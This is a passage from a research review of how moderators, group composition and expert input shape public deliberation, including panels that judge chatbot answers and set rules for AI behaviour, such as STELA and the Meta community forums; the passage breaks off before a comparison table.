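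Luskin and colleagues interpret the near-zero averages as a sign that participants weighed the arguments on their merits. They argue that conformity would have produced strong convergence and polarisation. This is plausible but indirect, because the study had no unmoderated groups for comparison. Two of the researchers, Robert Luskin and James Fishkin, have run Deliberative Polls around the world, so they are not neutral judges of the method.

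Their explanation for why other forums show stronger convergence and polarisation does not depend on the moderator. They point to three features of Deliberative Polls:

- Nobody asks the group to reach a decision or a consensus.
- The organisers discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussion.
- Random sampling and random assignment produce groups with varied opinions.

A project that wants raters to agree on one score would drop the first feature and might drop the second. Its groups would probably converge more, but it would be hard to tell how much of that came from the task. A moderator who keeps asking whether everyone can accept a 5 will get more agreement than one who asks only for reasons, but that agreement will be less useful.

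### The other people at the table

A group's verdict can also depend on who takes part, even with a moderator. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied a town hall event on the US budget deficit, held in 19 cities on the same day in 2010. Their data cover 2,793 people at 339 tables, usually with about ten people each. The organisers assigned people to tables at random within each city. A trained moderator at each table made sure everyone had a chance to speak and enforced the rules, but did not discuss the budget. Participants rated six proposals, such as raising taxes on the wealthy and cutting defence spending, before and after a full day of reading and discussion.

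The researchers treated each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = general left–right position + view of this particular proposal + random error

A change in either of the first two parts counted as persuasion if it depended on the other people at the table. Random assignment made this test possible because people did not choose to sit with those who already agreed with them.

The more conservative a person's table was, the further right that person's general position tended to move, and liberal tables had the opposite effect. People at the same table also moved together on particular proposals, beyond what their general positions would predict. Those who found the discussion informative tended to move against their own side. Liberals became more open to spending cuts, and conservatives became more open to taxing the wealthy. The main results also held in data from a 2007 event on health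 care in California.

Esterling and colleagues conclude that the groups did not polarise, but their test was narrow. They looked for an extra shift among people surrounded by their own side, such as conservatives moving right especially fast as their tables became more conservative, and found none. Still, a conservative at a conservative table tended to end up further right than a similar person at a liberal table. The Colorado experiment tested whether like-minded groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. By that measure, some of these tables might have polarised.

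Group members' influence on each other makes a verdict harder to reproduce, even if nobody's views become extreme. If two moderated groups rate the same chatbot answer and one happens to contain more people who dislike cautious answers, their final scores may differ more than their members' backgrounds alone would suggest. Larger or more carefully balanced groups would reduce the difference, as would averaging the scores of several groups.

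It is also hard to tell what moved people at the same table in the same direction. Esterling and colleagues argue that it wasn't conformity, because participants filled in the final survey privately. But participants did this at the end of the same day, and the effects of conformity can last for days. The moderators may also have had an influence. Each table had its own moderator, who could have moved the whole table by giving some arguments more time than others, even without saying anything about the budget. In the statistical model, that movement would be counted as the influence of the other participants. The organisers had trained the moderators to be neutral, but experiments with moderators who deliberately favour an option show that this kind of influence is possible.

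### The moderator or the rules?

The Finnish experiment tested the rules and the moderator together, so either might have prevented polarisation. Lindell and colleagues say they did not try to separate the two effects. The distinction matters to a developer because training a moderator and scheduling sessions is expensive, while printing five rules above a rating form costs almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that instructions matter on their own. In the Geneva experiment by Baccaro and colleagues, changing only the opening instructions seemed to affect how strongly members' opinions followed the group's. In classroom studies of attitudes to nanotechnology, prompts to think critically changed students' opinions more consistently than group discussion did, although most of the features tested had no effect. Neither result shows that rules work without someone to enforce them, and people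 enjoying a one-sided conversation may ignore a printed request to consider the other side.

An experiment could separate the two by assigning groups to four conditions:

| | No moderator | Moderator |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | Free discussion | Moderator shares out turns and asks for reasons, with no stated rules |
| **Rules** | Members receive the rules and apply them themselves | The full package |

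Each moderated condition would need several moderators, and the researchers would have to measure the spread of scores within groups as well as the averages. A condition in which people receive the rules and think alone would also show whether the discussion itself contributes anything.

### What would carry over to chatbot answers

The moderators in these studies were experts in running discussions, not in the subject. A similar moderator for a group rating chatbot answers would know how to draw out a quiet rater but might not know whether a scholarship rule exists. The moderator can ask whether anyone has checked the rule, but that helps only if a member knows the answer.

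The Finnish rule that there are no right or wrong opinions would also need changing. It is reasonable in a discussion about the place of Swedish in society, but it could discourage a rater from pointing out that a chatbot has invented a fact. A moderator could apply the rule to disputes about tone and caution, and ask for evidence in disputes about accuracy. The moderator would then have to separate matters of fact from matters of taste, and raters may disagree about that too.

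The discussions also varied in length, from two hours on one subject for the Finnish groups and a day for the American tables to less than four minutes per chat for the crowd workers who argued in pairs about labels. Nobody can moderate a two-hour discussion of each of 30,000 chatbot replies. A moderator would therefore be more useful in a few longer sessions where a varied group works out a general rule for new raters to apply alone, such as one for when a chatbot should refuse to guess whether someone qualifies for a scholarship.

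## Can a moderator change what the group agrees on?

A moderator who favours one option can win votes for it with three short statements, even in a secret ballot. The clearest evidence comes from a classroom experiment at Yale, where researchers randomly assigned each moderator a side. A national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe suggests that moderators also influence groups without being told what to say. The two studies looked at decisions about workloads and public spending, so they show how a moderator could steer a panel of chatbot raters but not how large the effect would be.

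### Three statements at Yale

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) studied moderators using votes that 107 students in an introductory politics course took on their own workload in 2007. The students chose between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one, and then between one cumulative exam and two smaller exams. The majority's choice bound the whole class. The students did not know their votes were being used to study moderators.

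The students first recorded their preferences privately. They then met in 24 groups of about five, each moderated by a graduate student, and discussed each choice for 15 minutes before a secret ballot. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the moderator to stay neutral or to support one option. Moderators who supported an option made three scripted statements, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Otherwise they could only nod or shake their heads at what students said. In the script for the long paper, for example, the moderator pointed out that students could use the short paper as a draft of the long one.

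Before the discussions, few students wanted the long paper or the cumulative exam. Support for both depended heavily on the moderator:

| What the moderator did | Votes for the long paper | Votes for the cumulative exam |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed neutral | 7 of 41 (17%) | 3 of 49 (6%) |
| Supported this option | 12 of 32 (38%) | 5 of 27 (19%) |
| Supported the other option | 1 of 34 (3%) | 0 of 31 (0%) |

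In *Participatory Decision Making*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Spada and Vreeland (2010) count how often students changed their minds. Their count combines the two ballots, so each student appears twice. The last column leaves out students who started undecided, because nearly all of them picked a side by the end and so counted as changing their minds.

| What the moderator did | Changed their minds | Without the undecided |
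|---|---|---|
| Stayed neutral | 15 of 90 (17%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |
| Pushed towards a change | 25 of 66 (38%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |
| Pushed against a change | 0 of 58 (0%) | 0 of 58 (0%) |

Few of those 58 votes were likely to change anyway. Of the 58, 53 came from students who already preferred the more popular option, and with a neutral moderator only 1 in 69 such students switched. If the 58 votes had changed at the same rates as those of similar students with neutral moderators, only about three would have changed, so finding no changes gives little support to the 2010 paper's conclusion that moderators are better at reinforcing opinions than at changing them.

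The more convincing evidence comes from cases where a moderator argued against the majority. Students who began with the popular option and heard the moderator support the other one changed 10 of their 49 votes, compared with the 1 in 69 above.

Because the ballots were secret, the students weren't just being polite to the moderator. But they voted immediately after the moderator's last statement, and nobody asked them again later, so the new opinions may not have lasted. The moderators also gave arguments along with their endorsements, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. For example, a student who had forgotten about reusing the draft had a good reason to reconsider.

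### Only 24 groups

Moderators who pushed for a change raised the switching rate by 21 percentage points compared with neutral moderators. Spada and Vreeland give a 99% interval of 3 to 39 points, but their calculation treats all 214 votes as independent, even though the votes came from 107 people in 24 groups run by only 12 moderators.

As a rough estimate, with 4.5 students per group and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.7. The interval of 3 to 39 points would then be closer to a 95% interval than a 99% one. Allowing for shared moderators and for students who voted twice could widen the interval further.

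The 2013 paper argues that no adjustment is necessary because the researchers formed the groups at random. That made the groups similar at the start, but the researchers then assigned a script to each whole group, and members of the same group influenced each other. The 2010 paper adjusted some of its analyses for shared groups and moderators, and its main results held, but even those adjustments are unreliable with only 12 moderators. The scripts probably changed votes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

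The moderator's effect could be larger for chatbot ratings, because a rater reading an unfamiliar answer about scholarships may have no settled view to defend, while the Yale students understood the choice and had firm preferences. The moderators also complained that their scripts paralysed them, whereas one of the researchers saw moderators interrupt, shout at and even threaten participants in participatory budgeting meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil. But the effect could also be smaller, because undergraduates may be unusually willing to listen to graduate students.

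### Moderators without a script

In 2004, the government of the island state of São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum on its spending priorities. Citizens at 56 sites met in groups of about 15 to 20 and answered set questions, such as whether to spend more on village roads or on roads between major centres. The organisers randomly drew discussion leaders from a pool of public officials and members of civil society organisations, then randomly assigned them to groups. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports that, in many cases, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

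Random assignment makes this estimate possible. If villages had chosen their own leaders, a village that wanted better roads might have picked someone who agreed, and the leader would have seemed to cause an opinion that was already there. When leaders are assigned at random, their groups are alike on average before they start talking. Some leaders ran more than one group. If groups with the same leader give more similar answers than groups with different leaders, beyond what chance would produce, the leader is the likely reason.

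The *moderator share* expresses this as a fraction:

moderator share = variance between moderators / total variance

The total includes the variance among groups that have the same moderator. Suppose three moderators each run four groups, and every group gives the scholarship answer a score out of 10:

| Moderator | Scores from the four groups | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| B | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 |
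| C | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 |

The variance of the three averages is 0.67 and the variance of all 12 scores is 1.17, so the moderator share is 57%.

This simple calculation exaggerates the moderators' influence, because their averages would differ somewhat by luck. If the three moderators had no effect, they would still appear to explain 18% of the variation on average. With six moderators running two groups each, the figure would be 45%.

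Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, deal with this problem by shuffling the leaders in their data many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a larger share than the real data. With this correction, they found little evidence that chief executives affect company performance, whereas earlier studies that divided up the variation in performance typically credited them with large effects. They did find clear effects for sports coaches.

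A share of one third could therefore be impressive or unremarkable, depending on the number of leaders and groups. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the result in São Tomé, because *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, Imai and Yamamoto's reanalysis of the forum, found that leaders had a significant effect on group decisions.

### Influence in which direction?

Even a large moderator share doesn't show that moderators pushed groups towards their own opinions. One leader might have explained a question more clearly than another, or called on different people. Humphreys and colleagues compared the groups' decisions with the leaders' own preferences and found that they tended to match. But they recorded those preferences about a week after the meetings. By then, some groups might have persuaded their leaders, and leaders who had failed to persuade their groups might have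 claimed to agree with them to look effective.

Imai and Yamamoto calculated how often the recorded preferences could differ from the leaders' original ones before it became unsafe to conclude that leaders moved groups towards their own preferences. The limit was about 25% of the time for the choice between primary and secondary schools, 14% for clinics or hospitals, and only 0.2% for road improvement or public transport. The data therefore can't establish that leaders generally had this effect. The estimate of how much the choice of leader mattered avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those preferences.

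The forum also had no groups without a leader, so it can't show how independent groups would have decided. At Yale, by contrast, the researchers chose which way to push, and votes moved that way. The forum adds evidence that the choice of moderator can matter in larger groups, with real public decisions and no script.

### When the moderator knows the subject

Neither study tested whether a subject expert would have more influence than these moderators did, but there are good reasons to expect it. The Yale moderators had no experience of designing course requirements, and the students could judge their arguments from their own experience of writing papers. A group discussing scholarships may have no way to check what an expert tells them. If the expert also decides who speaks and has the last word, a member with doubts has few chances to raise them. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2012 laboratory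 experiment by Park in which moderators whom participants saw as more expert had more influence.

Following an expert can be reasonable when the question is factual. Suppose an expert is right about scholarship rules 90% of the time and a typical member 60% of the time. A member who can't look up the rule will usually do better by believing the expert. But if the same expert moderates ten groups and all ten follow, they will all be wrong on the same 10% of questions, so their agreement is no better evidence than the expert's word.

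Expertise is a weaker basis for judging values than for judging facts. Knowing which scholarships accept applicants with industry experience doesn't qualify someone to decide how blunt an answer may be, or whether working one's way into a profession should count against an applicant. An expert may still know facts that bear on those questions, such as how often a discouraging answer stops people from applying, but the members can accept those facts and disagree about how much they matter. A moderator who says "this answer is too discouraging" makes both a factual claim and a value judgement, and the group may defer to the moderator on both.

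In *Do Experts Help or Hinder?*, Sprain, Merolla and Carcasson (2012) closely analysed one invited expert's contributions to a public discussion to suggest how experts might contribute best. Such a study can help organisers write instructions for experts, but it can't measure how much an expert changes a group's verdict.

### Safeguards and their costs

Organisers can limit steering or make it easier to detect, though every safeguard has a cost:

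| Safeguard | What it does | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several moderators for each question | Limits how many groups any one moderator can influence | More people to recruit and train; doesn't remove a preference they all share |
| Neutral scripts | Rule out endorsements and one-sided arguments | Moderators have less freedom to correct a mistake or follow up a useful point |
| Private ratings first | Show who changed their mind and in which direction | Take extra time and may make people reluctant to change |
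| Secret final ballots | Let members disagree with the moderator safely | Members don't have to defend their final scores to each other |
| Published moderator effects | Let outsiders see whether the verdict depended on the moderator | Need several groups per moderator; chance differences can look like bias |

Private ratings and secret ballots can't prevent steering on their own, because the Yale experiment used both and moderators still steered students. The private ratings did reveal the steering by showing what students had thought before they heard the moderator. Strict turn-taking, which helps stop advantaged members from dominating, may not protect a group from its moderator either. Some Yale groups required everyone to speak once before anyone spoke twice, and Spada and Vreeland found no sign that this changed the moderators' influence. With so few groups, they could easily have missed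 a moderate difference.

Scripts probably make moderators more alike. The 2013 paper found no differences between individual moderators, which it attributes to the scripts. But in the 2010 paper, moderators who rated their own ability highly changed more minds when they pushed for a change (18 of 37 votes, compared with 7 of 29). The researchers didn't assign ability at random, so this may be a coincidence. Choosing inexperienced moderators would be a poor safeguard anyway, since they may also be worse at drawing out quiet members.

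Spada and Vreeland also recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them, assigning moderators at random, and finding out the moderators' preferences beforehand. They suggest using several moderators with opposing views when the moderators have a lot at stake. But two moderators per group would roughly double the staff time, and two people arguing opposite sides could take over the discussion.

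### A panel that rates chatbot answers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the public finds the scholarship answer dismissive. It recruits 120 raters, randomly divides them into 24 groups of five, and randomly assigns six moderators to four groups each. Using six moderators instead of one requires more training but no more sessions. If each moderator typically pulls a group's score up or down by about one point, independently of the others, the average across all six will typically be off by about 0.4 points.

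Before the sessions, each moderator privately rates the answer, which avoids the timing problem in São Tomé. The raters also score it alone and write down a reason. Every group then receives the same written facts about scholarship rules, and the moderator reads from a neutral script to ask for reasons on both sides. If a member invents a rule, the moderator may point to the written facts but may not say how much the error should affect the score. Afterwards, the raters score the answer again in private, and once more a week later.

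The developer can then publish each moderator's own rating, their groups' before-and-after scores, and the moderator share. With six moderators and 24 groups, chance alone would produce an average share of 22%, so a share near that figure would not be a concern. A much larger share that also passes the shuffling test would mean that the verdict depended on who ran the discussion. The developer should then report the range of scores across moderators and repeat the exercise with new moderators before using the average as a rule for other raters.

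A small moderator share would not rule out steering, because the six moderators might all push in the same direction. If they all work for the developer and dislike blunt answers, their groups could agree closely for that reason. The influence of a program that moderates every group in the same way could go undetected too. To detect a shared push, the developer would need to randomly assign additional groups to discuss the same answer with the same written facts but no moderator.

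## Does access to expert knowledge change the verdict?

A live expert seems to have little further effect on people's attitudes once they have good prepared information. The most direct evidence comes from a British experiment on AI in public services, while a large American trial on health policy is harder to interpret. Neither study measured whether participants came to agree or asked them to rate chatbot answers.

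Here, "expert" means someone with special knowledge of the subject, not the moderator. Studying the two roles separately helps because the Yale moderators changed votes without such knowledge.

### Four ways to discuss medical evidence

*Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 trial in four parts of the United States. The deliberating groups discussed whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision, whatever the evidence shows, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Everyone in the trial received the same plain-language reading materials on medical research and the quality and cost of care. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four methods of deliberation or to a control group that received only the materials. In the end, 961 people deliberated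 and 377 were in the control group.

| Method | Length | Mode | Access to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief Citizens' Deliberation | 2 hours | One meeting, face to face | None |
| Online Deliberative Polling | 5 hours | Four weekly teleconferences | Recorded answers from three experts |
| Community Deliberation | 6 hours | Two meetings, with an online forum in between | Two experts on the forum |
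| Citizens' Panel | 20 hours | Two and a half days, face to face | Talks and live answers from seven experts |
| Reading only | 1 hour | Alone at home | None |

Participants answered seven factual questions and rated their attitudes on scales from 1 to 5, both before and afterwards. The next table compares each method with reading only, adjusting for participants' starting scores and personal characteristics. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

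| Difference from reading only | Brief, no experts | Online, recorded experts | Community, experts on a forum | Panel, live experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, in percentage points | **4** | 0 | 3 | **7** |
| It is important to know the medical evidence | 0.04 | **0.14** | **0.11** | **0.27** |
| Research matters more than a doctor's knowledge of the patient | **0.19** | 0.05 | **0.22** | 0.17 |
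| Evidence should come before preferences | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | **0.23** |

Before any adjustment, the share of correct answers rose by 8.1 points in the reading group, 12.5 in the brief groups, 10.7 in the online groups, 11.6 in the community groups and 17.2 in the panels. The brief groups, which had no experts, gained slightly more knowledge than the online and community groups, which had them.

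Those experts may still have been useful. Each adjusted knowledge estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between 4 and 3 is too small to interpret, and Carman and colleagues warn that these results do not compare the methods with each other. The panels' larger gains don't show that live experts work, either. The panels lasted ten times as long as the brief sessions, had at least twice as many members, and discussed five case studies instead of one. The online groups also had student moderators who intervened little, while the other methods used more active moderators. Any of these differences could have produced the gains. To isolate the experts' effect, the researchers would have needed to run some of the 20-hour panels without experts, or some of the two-hour groups with them.

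The knowledge test was also a poor way to measure what experts contribute, because its questions came from the reading materials. Scores could reflect an expert's help with a confusing paragraph, but not anything new the expert taught the group.

The results also have some statistical weaknesses. The 98 panel members would fill only about four panels of 24 to 30 people. The researchers treated members of the same group as independent because they found little clustering (an intraclass correlation mostly below 0.02). Even at 0.02, the design effect would widen the panels' margins of error by about a fifth, which would make their shift on preferences borderline. In the reading group, 91% of recruits took part, compared with 68% to 75% for the four methods, and people willing to give up a weekend may also be keener to learn.

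All the groups discussed one case that involved values as well as evidence. Hospitals that perform many operations tend to get better results, but sending patients there can mean longer journeys and less business for the local hospital. None of the four methods significantly changed attitudes to the three statements about this choice, one of which was that insurers should require children who need heart surgery to use a high-volume hospital. Carman and colleagues think the case was too complex to produce a clear shift in attitudes. Some participants cared most about clinical results, and others about personal, respectful care. An expert can report the survival rates at each hospital but can't tell people how much to value being treated near home.

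### A live expert in half the workshops

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, avoided the main problem with the American trial by varying only whether participants could question an expert. Nesta's *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services, held in 2025 with 280 participants. Half the workshops included a question-and-answer session with an independent AI expert. All of them lasted three and a half hours and used the same moderators, materials and online platform. They covered two tools: Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations, and Magic Notes, which drafts notes for social workers.

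Nesta found no meaningful difference between workshops with and without the expert in how participants rated the quality of the deliberation, how effective they thought the process was, or how far their attitudes to AI shifted. For both, it reports an average quality rating of 4.76 out of 5 and an average attitude shift of +0.39 on a five-point scale. These are probably overall averages rather than separate results for each condition, because Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, which compares the online and in-person workshops in the same programme, gives the same two figures as averages across all 36 workshops.

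Enjoyment was 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale in workshops with the expert, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Nesta's model treated each participant's score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the expert session + shift shared by that workshop + individual difference

It then tested whether including the expert session made the model fit the data better. The third term accounts for people in the same workshop sharing a discussion, whether lively or dull. Because they share it, the precision of the results depends heavily on the number of workshops, 18 in each condition, as well as the number of people.

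The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.6 points for the effect on enjoyment, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. In the same workshops, Nesta did find that people enjoyed meeting in person about half a point more than meeting online. For the other outcomes, Nesta doesn't report the difference between the two conditions or a margin of error, so readers can't tell how large an effect it might have missed.

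### What the workshops could not detect

The quality ratings had almost no room to rise, a problem known as a *ceiling effect*. If workshops without the expert averaged 4.76, even perfect scores in the workshops with the expert would have produced a difference of only 0.24. The rating also combined three statements about the group: that everyone could contribute, that people with different opinions could explain them, and that members paid attention to each other. An expert who answers questions about AI has little influence on any of these.

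The attitude measure is more relevant but still limited, because it averaged five attitudes: trust in public sector AI, comfort with it, its perceived benefit to society, people's sense that they can influence decisions about it, and how much they think they know about it. An expert who explained the risks well might make people feel more knowledgeable but less trusting, leaving the average unchanged.

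Nesta acknowledges that the experiment did not measure whether participants became better informed or reasoned better. Nesta reports that the Magic Notes workshops included a quiz on how the tool works, but the write-up of the expert experiment doesn't compare the scores.

The experiment doesn't compare the groups' verdicts on the tools either. According to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 60% of participants finished with a positive view of Consult's use in public services and 18% with a negative one. An expert might have changed those percentages, or brought the views within each group closer together, without affecting the four outcomes Nesta analysed. The experiment also used one expert on one topic, and Nesta notes that a live session might matter more where experts disagree.

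### Expertise on film and in person

Participants in both conditions had already watched nine short animated videos containing a good deal of expertise, so in Nesta's words the expert had "already been in the room". According to Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process*, an independent expert first assesses each tool against a standard list of risks, and this assessment determines what the videos must cover. Nesta's own team, an AI expert and the tool's developer then review the scripts for accuracy and balance. Nesta had also researched what participants were likely to ask, and the videos answered many of those questions.

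Experts can contribute *prepared expertise*, through a briefing, video or fact sheet made before the group meets, or *live expertise*, by answering the group's questions. Nesta tested what live expertise adds to prepared expertise. In the American trial, even the groups without experts had read materials on medical evidence. Neither study shows how people would have judged the issues without any expert knowledge.

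*Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* (Jensen, Hansen and colleagues, 2021), a Danish study, measured the two kinds of expertise one after the other. It recruited 89 people who closely resembled the adult population. Participants watched a 20-minute video about mammography, most of them at least twice, and then spent a day online in moderated small groups and in question sessions with a doctor, an anthropologist and a health economist.

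Only 1% of participants could answer more than two thirds of 13 factual questions correctly when they joined, compared with 56% after the video. The day with the experts brought no further significant change, and participants still had most of their new knowledge a month later. Yet 68% said the sessions with the experts had influenced their opinions most.

Both results could be right. The video may have taught people that screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and the experts may have helped them decide how much that should matter. People may also give a live conversation more credit than it deserves because it is easier to remember than a video. Jensen and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no comparison group that watched the video but never met the experts.

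### When the choice of expert matters

Prepared expertise helps make agreement stable, because every group receives the same information and outsiders can check it. But any mistakes in it also reach every group. The information about Magic Notes came mainly from surveys and interviews in local authority pilots and from testing by the developer's own engineers. If that information made the tool look too good, the videos could have misled all the groups in the same way, and only someone with outside knowledge, such as a live expert, would have been likely to notice.

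The choice of prepared material matters too. In Nesta's *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?*, 72 people divided points among six reforms to political party funding. Expert videos explaining the options, together with discussion, raised the share given to public funding from 13% to 14%. After a shorter segment on how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties, it rose to 22%. The examples apparently had more effect than the explanation, but there was no control group and everyone saw the material in the same order, so some of the later rise may be a delayed effect of the earlier discussion.

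Live experts can influence a group by prompting certain questions. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* (Leino, Kulha and colleagues, 2022) studied 70 people in Finland who discussed Covid-19 restrictions over a weekend. Half questioned two health experts on the first day, then a law professor and a sociologist on the second. The other half heard the same experts in the opposite order. Groups mostly asked the health experts about vaccines and infection, and the other two about legislation and the harm that restrictions caused.

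The participants who heard the health experts first moved 0.46 points on a five-point scale towards preferring clear orders to recommendations. After hearing the lawyer and the sociologist, they moved back 0.63 points. The other half of the participants hardly moved on either day. Leino and colleagues found no such swing on two other statements or in general support for restrictions, and neither the experts' field nor their order had a consistent effect. The swing may therefore be a coincidence. If it is real, a group that hears only one kind of expert could settle on a view that another expert would have reversed.

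An AI assistant could combine features of prepared and live expertise by using checked material to answer unexpected questions. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes a field study in Kirklees, in the north of England, in which one group of citizens had an assistant with local knowledge and another did not. Because there was only one group in each condition, the study can't separate the assistant's effect from ordinary differences between groups.

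### A medical answer and a joke

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that breast cancer screening rarely causes false alarms. Jensen and colleagues accepted as correct a figure of 100 to 200 false alarms for every 1,000 women offered screening every two years for 20 years. A fact sheet with this figure would let any group see that the answer is misleading, so different groups should reach the same conclusion. But only about a third of the Danish participants could give the figure correctly after the video, a fact sheet and a day with experts. Raters should therefore have the sheet in front of them while they score the answer.

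A fact sheet can't cover everything a chatbot might say. If an answer cites an unfamiliar study or describes an unusual patient, the group needs someone to ask. The American online groups wrote down their questions, and experts recorded answers for a later session. A developer could send the same recordings to every group, so that no group relied on a remark the others never heard. A second expert should check the recordings, since medical experts often disagreed when they adjudicated chatbot answers.

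Once the facts are right, the group may still disagree about how the chatbot should present them. Some members will want it to start with the lives that screening saves, and others with the women who are treated unnecessarily. More medical knowledge won't settle that disagreement, just as survival rates didn't settle the choice between hospitals.

Judging a joke about a group involves fewer facts. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about Scots being stingy because a user asked for one. An expert could explain where the stereotype comes from, whether any word in the joke is a slur, and how Scottish people tend to react to jokes like it. This could change the mind of a rater who had missed an insult. But people can accept all these facts and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell a joke that some of its targets dislike.

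At that point a live expert has no error left to correct, but the choice of expert can still influence the discussion. A specialist in discrimination would probably prompt questions about harm, and a comedian questions about context and intent. Organisers who want live experts should invite both, vary who speaks first between groups, and ask them not to score the joke. Prepared material should be balanced too, because a briefing that shows only chatbots refusing to tell such jokes could make refusal look normal, much as foreign examples seem to have made public funding look feasible.

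## What happened when the public deliberated on AI behaviour?

Several projects have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. They produced usable rules, changed some participants' opinions and, in one case, led to a slightly different model. But the organisers rarely measured whether participants came to agree about particular answers. As of 2026, no known study compares expert-moderated and unmoderated public panels on AI outputs.

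The projects also differ in who chose the material, who ran the discussion and who wrote up the result. Any of these people can influence what the public appears to want, so the account below identifies them for each project, starting with the one that involved experts most.

### Expert-moderated groups judge chatbot answers

STELA, the source of the scholarship exchange, comes closest to expert-moderated deliberation on AI outputs. Between December 2022 and March 2023, Bergman and colleagues held eight online sessions with 44 people. Twelve took part in the sessions for women, 12 in those for Southeast Asians, 11 in those for African Americans and nine in those for Latinos. Each session lasted 90 minutes and had four to six participants. The process had six steps:

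1. Specialists in abusive speech listed themes relevant to each community, and the researchers used a language model to generate hundreds of exchanges on each theme. The researchers then chose six to ten exchanges per session and edited some of them.
2. Participants read an introduction to chatbots and rated the exchanges alone, on a 7-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate". They also gave reasons.
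3. A professional moderator who knew language models well led the discussion, asking for reasons, sharing out turns and keeping time. A researcher listened out of sight and could help with difficult questions.
4. After discussing each exchange, participants rated it again without seeing each other's ratings.
5. Two researchers separately turned participants' comments into rules, then merged their lists into a set of 38.
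6. Four outside experts checked that the rules matched what participants had said.

Participants had some influence over the examples. In each community's first session, the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers when choosing exchanges for the second session.

The main article reports the rules but not the two rounds of ratings, so it provides no evidence on whether moderated discussion brought people closer together. Even if the ratings converged, the study couldn't show whether the moderator was responsible, because it had no unmoderated groups. Participants also gave their second ratings straight after each discussion, too soon to show whether any agreement lasted.

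The rules don't show agreement either. When one participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. They also kept rules that only one of the two researchers had spotted. A single person's objection could therefore become a rule even if the rest of the group had no strong view.

Some rules have broader support. Groups from three of the communities separately objected to chatbots making assumptions about users, and the researchers merged their objections into one rule. The scholarship answer breaks that rule by inferring from a job that the user is no longer underprivileged. All four communities also wanted reliable sources and no harmful stereotypes. This is some evidence that different groups can reach similar conclusions, although the same researchers interpreted all the discussions.

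### How the public's rules differed from developers' rules

Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with published rules for three AI models: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table shows the share of each set's classifications that fell into seven of them:

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
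|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respects rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Participants cared more than developers about balance, useful detail and admitting uncertainty, while developers put more weight on preventing harm. Part of this difference probably arose because the researchers had left the most toxic exchanges out of the examples. People who never see a chatbot threaten someone have little reason to ask for a rule against threats. Similarly, the absence of rules about human rights doesn't mean that participants were indifferent to them.

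A second group of experts reviewed the rules against legal standards and human rights principles. The researchers kept this feedback out of the final rules because they wanted to defer to participants. They leave open how to handle rules that conflict, as when the most helpful answer isn't the most harmless one, and whether raters would interpret the rules consistently. Asking new raters to apply the rules would be a better test of the result than counting them.

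### Forums with experts but no human moderator

Meta has paid for a series of much larger forums, run with Stanford University. Experts answered questions but didn't moderate the small groups, and participants judged general policies instead of particular answers. In the October 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend on questions such as whether a chatbot should remember past conversations. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' conclusions.

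The organisers set the agenda. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company, wrote the educational materials, which included arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checked the briefings and supplied many of the experts for the question sessions. Stanford researchers wrote the main report from participants' survey answers, while BIT analysed a sample of the discussions and wrote recommendations for technology companies.

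According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, participants met in 166 groups of about ten. An automated platform ran these meetings. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it manages a queue of speakers, cuts off long speeches and privately prompts quiet people to speak. It can also suggest an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected. It does not summarise or ask for consensus. It also does not correct false statements, so another member or an expert has to correct any false claims about chatbots.

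The platform's developers cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate with a human moderator in person, with a human moderator by video, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The trial covered drug policy and motoring taxes, so it gives only indirect support for using the platform to discuss AI. Similar shifts in opinion also don't show that the groups reached similar levels of agreement.

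### Which views moved

Chang and colleagues compared the participants with 1,108 people who answered the same surveys but didn't deliberate:

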